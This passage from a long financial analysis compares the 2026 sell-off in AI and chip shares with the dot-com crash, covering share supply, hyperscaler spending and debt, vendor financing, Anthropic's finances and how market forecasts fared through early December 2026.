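Telecoms companies did even worse because they had borrowed so much to build their networks. Many had laid fibre-optic cable in the belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year, an error that makes a two-year forecast about 40 times too high. By 2002 less than 5% of America's long-distance fibre was in use, by some estimates, and people called the rest "dark fibre". Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July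 with what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

The American economy was in recession from March to November 2001. Consumers kept spending, but businesses cut their investment sharply. The Nasdaq Composite had lost 78% by October 2002 and did not set a new record until April 2015. Demand eventually caught up with the networks, as Croucher (2026) points out in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, but many of the companies that built them had not survived.

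In 2000 business investment peaked more than six months after share prices. If chip shares peaked for good in June 2026, a similar delay would put the peak in AI investment around the beginning of 2027. The strategist Dhaval Joshi, who did not base his forecast on 2000, also expected capital spending to peak around then, probably in late 2026 or the first half of 2027 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *There isn't just one AI bubble, strategist says*).

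### The supply of new shares

Some economists think the crash began because there were suddenly too many internet shares for sale. When a company goes public, its founders and early investors usually agree not to sell their own shares for about six months (a lock-up). Internet companies typically sold less than a fifth of their shares to the public at first, so most of the supply was still to come. Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania*, calculated that lock-ups on almost $300 billion of internet shares had expired by the summer of 2000, about a quarter of the value of the internet companies in their sample at the end of February.

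In their explanation, the extra shares mattered because pessimists had found it hard to sell internet shares short, which left optimists to set the price. Suppose ten investors value a share at $100, $90, $80 and so on down to $10, and each is willing to own ten million shares. If only 20 million shares are for sale, the two most optimistic investors buy them all and the price is about $90. If lock-ups expire and 50 million are for sale, the price has to fall to about $60 to attract the fifth investor, even though nobody has changed their mind about the company.

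On Schultz's highest estimate, lock-ups account for 13 percentage points of the 58% fall, while the decline of the whole market accounts for 42. Sales of new and unlocked shares were growing fastest in March and April 2000, just as prices collapsed. Schultz tested whether this added supply caused the collapse by looking at shares still under lock-up, which should have held up best because their supply was fixed. They lost 61% in the five weeks of the crash, more than the 54% lost by shares whose lock-ups had expired months earlier.

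Ofek and Richardson allowed for a less direct effect, in which falling prices for some internet shares destroyed optimism about all of them. That would explain why locked-up shares fell too. This effect is much harder to test, and Schultz found no sign that internet shares did worse in months when more lock-ups expired. The increase in shares available for sale probably contributed to the crash without being its main cause.

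Companies sold far more shares in June 2026 than internet companies did in the 13 months to April 2000, when they sold $53.6 billion, or about $100 billion in 2026 prices. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its flotation and another $25 billion from bonds days later, according to *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* (Ma, 2026). Alphabet raised nearly $85 billion by selling shares, and Nvidia borrowed $25 billion in its first bond sale since the AI boom began. BTW Media gives a lower figure for Alphabet, $49.6 billion of equity in the second quarter, perhaps because part of the sale was not complete by the end of June.

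Even on the higher figure, the two share sales together raised less than a tenth of the $2.2 trillion that the companies in SOX lost in July. The sales may have drawn some money away from chip shares, but they were too small to explain much of the fall.

A larger supply of shares may reach the market later. SpaceX sold only about 4% of its shares, based on the $2.2 trillion market value that Lamont used. The usual six-month lock-up would end in December 2026, and the remaining shares make up a larger part of the American market than all the internet shares released from lock-up in 2000 did. But large flotations often release shares in stages, and Elon Musk may keep most of his.

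The sellers also had different motives. Many internet companies in 2000 had to sell shares to stay open, whereas Alphabet could have slowed its building programme instead of selling shares. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) nevertheless saw a wave of large flotations as a possible sign of late-cycle exuberance.

### Capex and the cash to pay for it

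Xu thought the biggest difference from 2000 was that the buyers were spending their own money. Most of the spending on AI came from companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, whose existing businesses produce large amounts of cash. They could keep building for some time even if investors refused to lend to them.

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $39.1 billion and it spent $44.9 billion on capex, so its free cash flow was −$5.9 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Google goes cash flow negative for the first time* reports that this was the first negative quarter since the company went public in 2004. Free cash flow had been $10.1 billion in the previous quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet's AI capex problem grows*.

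Fortune (2026) misleadingly described this as less cash entering the company than leaving it. Free cash flow excludes money raised from investors, and Alphabet raised about $70 billion from shares and bonds that quarter. Its free cash flow over the previous 12 months was still $53.3 billion, according to BTW Media. Alphabet was in no danger of running out of money, but its business did not generate enough cash that quarter to pay for everything it was building.

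Alphabet's record profit of $112 billion did little to help pay its bills. About $77 billion, or 69%, came from a rise in the value of shares Alphabet owned in other companies, mainly SpaceX and Anthropic. Alphabet had not sold those shares, so the gain brought in no cash. Without that gain, the profit would have been about $35 billion.

Investors also disliked that spending was set to keep rising. Even the low end of Alphabet's new capex plan for 2026 was about $8 billion more than analysts had expected, according to Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* (2026). Management warned that spending would be significantly higher in 2027, and a company filing showed more than $800 billion in commitments to buy goods and services. Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings* said the spending was already earning real returns in cloud computing and advertising, and left its estimate of the shares'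 value unchanged, but it expected free cash flow to stay negative in the coming quarters.

Amazon was in a similar position. On 20 July Axios reported that analysts expected its free cash flow for 2026 to be below −$12 billion, but expected it to end the year with more than $100 billion in cash, far more than any internet start-up had in 2000.

The same article described how the boom could end even if no buyer runs out of money. Any one hyperscaler might sensibly cut spending to save cash, especially if cheaper Chinese models reduce the need for computing power. If they all did so at once, chipmakers would all lose much of their revenue. In 2000 many customers were forced to stop buying. Hyperscalers' cash makes a sudden halt less likely now, but a slump is still possible if they choose to spend less.

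### Debt on and off the balance sheet

Concern about AI debt came before the July sell-off. In *Financing the AI boom*, a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected AI companies to rely less on their own cash and more on debt, and judged the risks to the financial system moderate. In May the ECB warned that private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks, could spread losses to European investors if AI earned less than expected, Asia Business Daily reported.

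By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year to pay for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites these figures from the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability. Such borrowing made up about 31% of new bonds from financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6% in 2023.

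A lot of the risk does not appear as debt on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. Suppose a developer wants to build a $10 billion data centre. A hyperscaler signs a lease that will begin when the building is ready, and the developer borrows the $10 billion against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler records no liability until it starts using the building, although it has already promised to pay.

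Meta built its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl owned 80%, so the $27 billion of debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet. The bonds had a strong credit rating of A+ but paid 6.58% interest, a high rate for that rating, which suggests that buyers saw more risk than the rating agency did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, uses Hyperion to illustrate the ECB's findings.

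The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of these obligations at seven large technology companies in mid-2026. Over $1 trillion was for leases that had not started. The rest was mainly guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. The ECB counted more than $4 trillion at the same seven companies plus Anthropic. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion probably explain much of the difference, though the two central banks also used different methods.

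Comparing these totals with ordinary debt exaggerates the burden, as the Fed cautioned. A promise to pay $10 billion a year for 15 years adds $150 billion to the total, but at 5% interest it is worth about $104 billion today. The totals may also count some promises twice. If Anthropic agrees to rent computing power from Google, and Google agrees to lease a data centre to supply it, the ECB's total could include both contracts for the same machines.

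The ECB compared this funding with the years before 2008 as well as with the dot-com boom. In December 2007 Citigroup had to take back $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had kept off its books. But those vehicles depended on loans that lenders could refuse to renew within months. Data-centre leases and bonds run for many years, so a disappointment would hurt hyperscalers more slowly. In the ECB's bad case, the hidden debt would gradually appear on their balance sheets and their credit ratings would fall.

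Lenders would suffer more from an AI slump than they did in July, when most of the losses fell on shareholders. The Fed estimated that the largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers. Bond funds and life insurers held some of the riskiest debt. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that complicated arrangements like these can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

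### When suppliers fund their customers

Telecoms equipment makers in the late 1990s often lent customers the money to buy their products, a practice called vendor financing. By September 2000 Lucent, America's largest maker of telephone equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its yearly sales. One of these customers, Winstar, which provided wireless internet connections to offices, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Lucent lost the loan and the customer, and its sales fell by more than half in two years.

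Chipmakers in 2026 mostly used other methods. They bought shares in AI companies, and they guaranteed the resale value of chips that customers used as security for loans, according to Yicai's report on the Fed's findings. Suppose a chipmaker guarantees that $100 million of chips will be worth at least $40 million in three years. If the chips then sell for $15 million, the chipmaker owes the lender $25 million. Used chips are most likely to sell for that little when demand for new ones is weak, so the chipmaker would have to pay as its sales were falling.

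Such deals can raise reported sales. For example, a chipmaker might sell $50 billion of chips to outside customers in each of two years, with the chips costing 40% of their price to make. In the second year, it might also invest $10 billion in an AI start-up, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to outside customers | $50 billion | $50 billion |
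| Sales to the start-up | $0 | $10 billion |
| Reported sales | $50 billion | $60 billion |
| Profit on chips | $30 billion | $36 billion |
| Cash left after making chips and investing | $30 billion | $26 billion |

Sales and profits rise by 20%, although outside customers buy no more than before and the chipmaker ends the year with less cash. If investors value the chipmaker at 20 times profits, the extra $6 billion of profit adds $120 billion to its market value. If the start-up then fails and nobody replaces its orders, the chipmaker's sales fall back to $50 billion and it has to write off its $10 billion stake.

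The sales are real in that the start-up receives the chips and can use them. Suppliers in many industries fund their customers, often for good reasons. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and a chipmaker may understand a young AI company's prospects better than a bank does. If the start-up earns enough from its own customers to pay for next year's chips, the investment has helped create lasting demand.

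The best way to tell the two cases apart is to check how much of the start-up's computing bill its own customers cover. It also helps to know whether outside lenders would lend on similar terms without the chipmaker's guarantee, and whether the chips are heavily used. A healthy start-up should need less support from its supplier each year. If the supplier has to invest more each year just to keep sales level, the growth is probably circular.

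Companies publish too little for outsiders to apply these tests properly. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The Review found that these deals inflate the revenue investors expect from both chipmakers and cloud companies. Nvidia owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, all of which need its chips.

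Nvidia could bear losses on such deals far more easily than Lucent could. Its profit in the quarter it reported in November 2026 was about eight times the total Lucent had promised its customers, or about four times after adjusting for inflation. Losing the customers' orders would hurt Nvidia's shareholders much more than losing its stakes in them.

### Microsoft, Amazon and the orders from Anthropic

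The results that ended the July sell-off were good evidence of demand. Amazon's cloud business grew at its fastest rate in more than four years, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company could not install computers quickly enough. According to Philequity's column, customers had already reserved most of the capacity Amazon was adding for 2027 and a significant part of what it planned for 2028. In the 2000 crash, by contrast, telecoms companies had fibre that no one was using.

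Microsoft's capital spending grew by about 70%, to roughly $41 billion for the quarter, much faster than Azure's revenue. Spending can grow faster than revenue for a while without being wasteful, because a data centre earns nothing until it opens. If that continues for years, each dollar of new equipment is bringing in less revenue.

The column also quoted the finance professor Jeremy Siegel, who said that investors reward capital spending when it has a clear path to earning money. That doesn't explain why investors sold Alphabet and then bought Microsoft a week later. Alphabet's cloud revenue had grown nearly twice as fast as Azure's, and its cloud operating profit had more than tripled to $8.8 billion. But Alphabet had raised its spending plan by more than analysts expected, while Microsoft had kept to its own.

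Alphabet had $514 billion of unfilled cloud orders, about five years of cloud revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. Such orders are reliable only if the customers can pay for them. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are among the largest buyers of cloud computing. If one of them could not pay, several suppliers would lose orders they were counting on at the same time.

Anthropic's finances show why people disagree about that danger. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Revenue therefore covered about 97% of its operating costs, a share few internet start-ups reached in 2000.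 The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

This is strong evidence that demand for Anthropic's products was not circular, even though Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia owned part of the company. Future demand is less certain. The filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would need 13 years to take in that much revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it had in that quarter, it would need two years.

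Growth that fast can't continue for long, and it had already slowed from about 144% the quarter before. Whether Anthropic can afford the commitments also depends on when the payments fall due and whether it can resell capacity it doesn't need. WorldCom's planners went wrong using the same kind of arithmetic, in which a small error in a rapid growth rate compounds into a large error in the equipment needed. But they had misjudged how fast traffic was already growing, while Anthropic's revenue to date is on record and only its future revenue is uncertain.

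### What changed between July and November

The table compares conditions in 2026 with the main stages of the 2000 crash.

| Stage of the 2000 crash | July 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large sales of new shares | Present | Present, with a record flotation by Anthropic |
| Customers short of cash | Mostly limited to smaller AI companies | Most American hyperscalers had negative free cash flow |
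| Funding markets closed | No | No, but borrowing cost more |
| Suppliers funding customers | Present | Present, though Nvidia promised to be more selective |
| Cancelled orders and idle equipment | No cancellations, though Meta planned to rent out spare computing power | No sign of them in Nvidia's sales |

The largest change after July was in the hyperscalers' free cash flow. By November, Croucher reported, the ECB had found that it had turned negative during the year at most American hyperscalers, so Alphabet's negative quarter could no longer be treated as an exception. The ECB also cited forecasts that the largest technology companies' capex could total about $5.5 trillion by 2030. It accepted that the hyperscalers' profits had broadly kept up with expectations, so they were borrowing because of heavy spending rather than failing businesses.

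Companies investing in AI could still raise money easily, but at a higher cost. In a letter of 6 November to members of the European Parliament, ECB president Christine Lagarde (2026) wrote that heavy bond sales had raised hyperscalers' borrowing costs in both dollars and euros, but that euro area investors had absorbed the bonds smoothly. Anthropic then completed the largest flotation in history, which would have been impossible if the market had been as closed as it was in 2001. Technology shares fell steeply that same week, which made it less certain that the next company could float.

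Investors and bankers had also become more worried. When the Fed surveyed 23 of its market contacts in September and October, 87% named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50% in its spring survey. The survey measures concern, not the actual risk, and much of that concern may have come from the July sell-off.

Xu's argument that hyperscalers could build without outside money was therefore much stronger in July than in November. Hyperscalers could still protect themselves by spending less, which most internet start-ups could not do in 2000, but their suppliers would then lose orders. Nvidia faces the same choice on a smaller scale. After the November fall, it said it would be "disciplined and selective" about supporting customers. This reduces its potential losses if they fail, but makes it harder for the weakest to keep buying its chips.

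## How the comparisons fared after July

By early December 2026, four months of prices were available to test the comparisons, each of which had implied something different.

If the summer of 2026 resembled December 1996, AI shares could stay expensive and keep rising for years. Four months is too short a time to confirm the comparison, though a deep and lasting fall would count against it.

The comparison with 1998 is much easier to test. The Nasdaq Composite hit a low on 8 October 1998, reached a new record within two months, and after four months was more than 60% above the low. If 2026 followed the same course, AI shares should have regained their records by about the end of September and been far above their July lows by December.

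If the 2026 fall followed the pattern of 2000, rallies would fail and the losses would spread beyond technology. After its first plunge in spring 2000, the Nasdaq Composite rose by about a third between late May and the start of September, but it stopped well short of its March record and was below its May low by November. A similar rebound from the end of July 2026 could last for weeks but would not return AI shares to their June records.

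### Whether July was a correction

Reports differ on whether the July sell-off reached 10% because some use the Nasdaq-100 and others the Nasdaq Composite, and some use intraday instead of closing prices. The Nasdaq-100 was 10% below its record during trading on 28 July, as 每日经济新闻's *纳斯达克100指数自纪录高点下跌10%* (2026) reported, but it did not close in a correction, a fall of at least 10%, until the next day. The Composite closed at most 9.8% below its record, just short of a correction.

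The subtitle of *The Nasdaq 100 Briefly Fell Into a Correction* (Ehsan, 2026) implies that the index first fell 10% from its high in October, but the text correctly lists July's closing low of 27,192 among three such falls in 2026. The index lost only 6.61% over the whole month, according to 中财网's *AI资本开支加速兑现 纳斯达克100八月震荡偏涨* (2026), because it began July below its record and rebounded in the last two days.

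### The recovery up to 6 October

At first the recovery was even faster than in 1998. The S&P 500 set a record on 4 August, four trading days after the July low. The Nasdaq-100 gained 9.3% over the same four days and its companies regained $3.5 trillion of market value, according to 金融界's *科技股强劲反弹 助推纳指100市值四日飙升3.5万亿美元* (2026).

In *美股创出新高！*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Dong Jing (2026) treats Situational Awareness's forced sale as the bottom of the market, as the comparison with 1998 would suggest. But Dong also mentions hopes of a deal with Iran, which sent oil down by about 6% on 4 August, and purchases by traders who needed to close bets on lower prices. Strong profits helped too. The quick rebound fits the forced-selling explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the recovery was due to the end of forced selling.

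The table shows how far the two main indices recovered, and where they stood in early December. The June figures are estimates.

| | Nasdaq-100 | SOX |
|---|---|---|
| June record | About 30,550 | More than 13,900 |
| Close on 29 July | 27,192 | About 29% below its record |
| Close on 6 October | 31,224 | 13,218 |
| Early December | 26,887 on 4 December | 9,627 on 2 December |

On 4 August, the Nasdaq-100 was still about 3% below its June record, but by 6 October it had risen to close about 2% above it.

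SOX almost certainly never regained its June record. It fell 737.30 points, or 5.29%, on 26 June, according to 金融界's *美股半导体板块遭重创！费城指数暴跌5.29%，安森美狂泻23.66%，AI大顶* (2026), which implies a close of about 13,940 the day before, already below its peak. It made little progress for much of the summer, standing at 12,418 during trading on 7 August and at 12,280 on 21 September, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨幅扩大至3%，报12279.52点* (2026). On 6 October it was still at least 5% below its 25 June close.

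In early October, the comparison with 1998 looked right for large technology companies as a group but only partly right for chipmakers, whose shares had fallen the most.

### The falls of October and November

Chip shares began falling the day after the Nasdaq-100's record. SOX fell 15.7% over eight straight sessions, its longest losing streak since October 2008, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). The S&P 500 lost only 1.6% between 6 and 19 October, so the decline was as narrow as it had been in July.

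On Friday 30 October Intel's shares fell 28.6% after the company forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, below the $16.5 billion it had just reported for the third quarter. SOX dropped 7.2%, which took its loss for the month to 15.4%. The Nasdaq-100 was 10% below its record at one point that day and closed 9.1% below it. It closed in correction territory early the following week.

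The midterm elections on 3 November made matters worse, because investors expected more political opposition to new data centres. On 5 November SOX fell even more than it had on 5 June. EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026) reports a fall of 12.25%, while EconoTimes' later *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (2026) reports 11.48%. The index regained more than half of that loss the next morning.

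In the worst week, in mid-November, the Nasdaq fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value, Croucher reported. Anthropic's record flotation took place that week, and Croucher argued that it had tested how much investors would pay for AI when ten-year Treasury yields were close to 5%.

The flotation was only one of several causes. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the same week, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal that also drew lawmakers' attention. That fall accounted for roughly $1 trillion, about a quarter of the total loss. Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year, but investors still sold. The board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November and the shares jumped, which suggests that part of the previous week's loss had little to do with the value of AI.

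On 20 November SOX closed at 8,408.59, about 40% below its June record and at least 15% below its July low. Greenwood, Shleifer and You counted a 40% fall within two years as a crash, and chip shares met or nearly met that threshold five months after their peak. This does not settle which precedent was right, because SOX also roughly halved between August 1997 and October 1998, then rose several times over by March 2000.

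Prices recovered in the last week of November. By 2 December SOX had gained 14.5% from its low (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*, 2026). The S&P 500 closed at 7,404.20 on 1 December, as AI shares rose for another day (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026). The next day investors again moved from technology into health care, and the Dow completed its longest run of gains since May 2025 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues*, 2026).

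On Friday 4 December the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4% to 24,186, about 1% below its July low of 24,442.94. The Nasdaq-100 closed at 26,887, also about 1% below its July low (24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026)).

The prediction that 2026 would repeat the boom after October 1998 clearly failed. A narrower prediction from the same comparison, that prices would rebound once Situational Awareness had finished selling, was correct. The autumn falls had new causes, including Intel's forecast, the elections and Nvidia's scandal, which no one could have predicted from a fund's forced sale in July.

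The comparison with 2000 fits chip shares better than the Nasdaq-100. The SOX chip index rose about 30% between its July low and 6 October, failed to reach its record and then dropped well below the July low, much as the Nasdaq Composite had done in 2000. But the Nasdaq-100 set new records in the autumn, which is inconsistent with a crash that began in June.

A supporter of the comparison could move the peak to 6 October. The July sell-off would then match one of the Nasdaq's falls before its final peak, such as the 11% drop in the summer of 1999, rather than the start of the crash. That may turn out to be true, but people made a different claim in July. If the starting date moves after every new record, the comparison can't be shown to be wrong until the boom is over.

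### Forecasts made in June and July

On 17 July, Tom Lee, co-founder of the research firm Fundstrat, said of the falling AI shares, "I think those names are going to bounce later this year." He added that he didn't think the trade was over. Ma (2026) reported his comments the next day in *A massive margin call and ‘push-button liquidity’ have torched stocks*.

They did bounce, but only after SOX had fallen by about another tenth. By 6 October SOX was well above its level on the day Lee spoke, but by 2 December it was more than 10% below that level. On 4 December the Nasdaq Composite was about 5% below its level on the day he spoke. Lee was right about the rebound, but investors who followed his advice to keep their shares benefited only if they sold in the autumn. He also expected AI companies to have years of growth ahead, and it is too early to judge that prediction.

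Lee's reason for calling the July fall healthy held up less well. He pointed out that only parts of the market were falling and that investors had "ballast", such as shares in the largest technology companies. But in November the S&P 500 fell more than a tenth from its peak, and Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, was one of the main causes. Lee's claim about borrowed money was better supported. He estimated that investors' margin debt had grown 54% in a year, one of the six largest increases in 60 years, and said it was making prices more volatile.

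Charles Lemonides of Valueworks expected chip shares to bounce but not to lead the market again. They did lead for a while in August. Chipmakers produced almost all of the gain that took the S&P 500 to a record 7,799.80 on the 13th, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at a Record as Semiconductors Drive the Gain* (2026). But his forecast was good over the whole period, since the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100 both passed their June records and SOX did not.

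Lemonides was cautious because of shrinking profit margins, and the evidence on them is mixed. Intel expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to drop from 44.1% in the third quarter to 38% in the fourth. It also faced a slowdown in personal computer sales because expensive memory was putting off buyers. Nvidia's profit margin had not changed. Lemonides could still be right about margins across the industry as a whole.

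In late June, the research firm Capital Economics made a more exact forecast. It wrote that the AI rally might be near its end, Ma reported on 26 June. It expected one last surge to take the S&P 500 to 8,250 at the end of 2026, followed by a fall to 6,500 by the end of 2027.

The surge had not arrived by 4 December. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 that day, slightly lower than when Capital Economics published its forecast, and would have had to gain 13% in less than four weeks to reach 8,250. The 2027 forecast of 6,500 could still prove correct, and the index would have to fall only another 11% to reach it. If that happens without the index reaching 8,250 first, Capital Economics will have been right about the bubble, but its advice will have hurt anyone who held on for the final surge.

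James Reilly, an economist at the firm, had also warned that the whole stock market would be in "big trouble" if chipmakers began to struggle. That looked wrong for most of October, because SOX fell by a sixth while the S&P 500 barely moved. His warning fits November better, although higher bond yields and the elections were also pushing down other shares.

JPMorgan's analysts raised their year-end target for the S&P 500 to 7,800 in the same week of June. The index closed 0.2 points short of that on 13 August, but in early December it was 7% away. The analysts had assumed that the Federal Reserve would leave interest rates alone until 2027, but it raised them in September. They had also warned of a bumpy path and a possible "flash crash" in the most popular shares. That warning was useful, but it was hard to get wrong because it gave no date or size.

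### The same companies in 2000 and 2026

On 22 November James Mackintosh of the *Wall Street Journal* compared how far the same companies had fallen in the two years. The figures below are losses from each year's high, taken from a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *WSJ увидела сходство распродаж акций ИИ с крахом доткомов* (2026).

| | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
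| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| S&P 500 | Almost 15% | 12% |

Mackintosh thought a speculative bubble in data centres and their equipment was deflating. Micron's shares had nearly quadrupled in three months and then lost more than half their value. CoreWeave's had more than quadrupled after its 2025 flotation and then fallen back to the offer price.

These numbers are strong evidence that profitable companies can fall as far as they did in 2000, but weaker evidence that 2026 was following the same course. The 2000 column reflects prices at the end of that December, almost two years before the crash ended. Intel and Oracle had reached their highs only around the start of September, and both eventually lost more than 80%. Nvidia was a small maker of graphics chips for computer games in 2000, so investors can learn little from its fall then about the company it has become. The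 2026 column uses prices from the market's low on 20 November, before chip shares rebounded.

Mackintosh's important difference is that the selling in 2026 mostly hit companies connected to AI, while in 2000 it hit many kinds of business. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because many shares outside technology also rose in 2000, and the equal-weighted S&P 500 returned almost 10% that year.

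The American economy was also still resilient in November 2026, whereas a recession in 2001 had brought a second wave of selling. But it was too early for this difference to be reassuring. The 2001 recession began a year after the Nasdaq's peak, so a writer in November 2000 could also have called the economy resilient. By November 2026, five months had passed since SOX's peak and less than two since the Nasdaq-100's.

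Mackintosh also described how a continued fall in share prices could start a recession. Companies might build fewer data centres, which would hurt equipment makers, power suppliers and their lenders. Households that had lost money on shares might spend less. The first sign of weakness in employment came on 4 December, when the government reported that American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Economists had expected them to add 90,000. But one weak month is far from a recession, and unemployment edged down to 4.0%.

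### Those who still rejected the comparison with 2000

Jim Cramer, who hosts a stock market programme on CNBC, dismissed the comparison with 2000 on 5 November, the day SOX fell by more than 11%. Lange (2026) reports his argument in *Jim Cramer Says the AI Sell-Off "Is Not Like 2000"*. Cramer said that buyers in 2000 had bid up hundreds of worthless companies, but that most of the market in 2026 had never got out of control and the falling shares belonged mainly to "lucrative companies with stocks that went too high".

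That fairly describes why the losses might stop sooner, but profits did not protect Cisco's shareholders in 2000. Cramer also called the decline orderly. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing, gave him some support. It had peaked at 21 that week, well below the 30 that signals serious fear. But the Nasdaq's worst week in six years began eleven days later.

Cramer argued that if opposition to data centres meant companies could build fewer of them, existing computing power would become scarcer and more valuable. That would help the cloud companies that own data centres, but not chipmakers, which earn their money when someone builds a new one.

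Cramer himself worried about debt. CoreWeave and Nebius had borrowed billions to build, and he warned that not all such companies would survive. He did not claim to know where prices would stop falling, and he advised people to hold some cash.

On 20 November the technology analyst Dan Ives blamed a "perfect storm" that included Huang's resignation, the elections and a central bank intent on raising rates, and told investors that selling was the wrong move. Chip shares rose over the next two weeks, so he was right in the short run.

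The industry's sales also supported the optimists. Worldwide chip sales in September were 146.8% higher than a year earlier, and Nvidia expected its revenue to grow by another 12% or so in the quarter ending in January. In 2000, suppliers' sales also kept growing for months after their shares peaked, so these figures can't rule out a later slump. They do show that the 40% fall in chip shares came before any general fall in demand.

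The first bad news about demand from a leading AI company came on 4 December. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* describes a report that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. CoreWeave fell 12.2% and Nebius 11.5%. Oracle, which has a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with data centres, fell 9.5%. Nvidia fell 7.8%, partly because it had delayed a quarterly filing.

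Luke Lango, a technology analyst, said on 1 December that sellers were "running out of ammunition". On 4 December he called OpenAI's figures arguably the worst news since the sell-off began, because the case for AI shares assumed that demand would grow exponentially. He still thought customers were probably moving to other AI companies, since Anthropic's revenue was growing healthily. Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% that day. If he is right, total demand for computing power may hold up, but OpenAI may need less than it ordered, and its suppliers have built to meet those orders.
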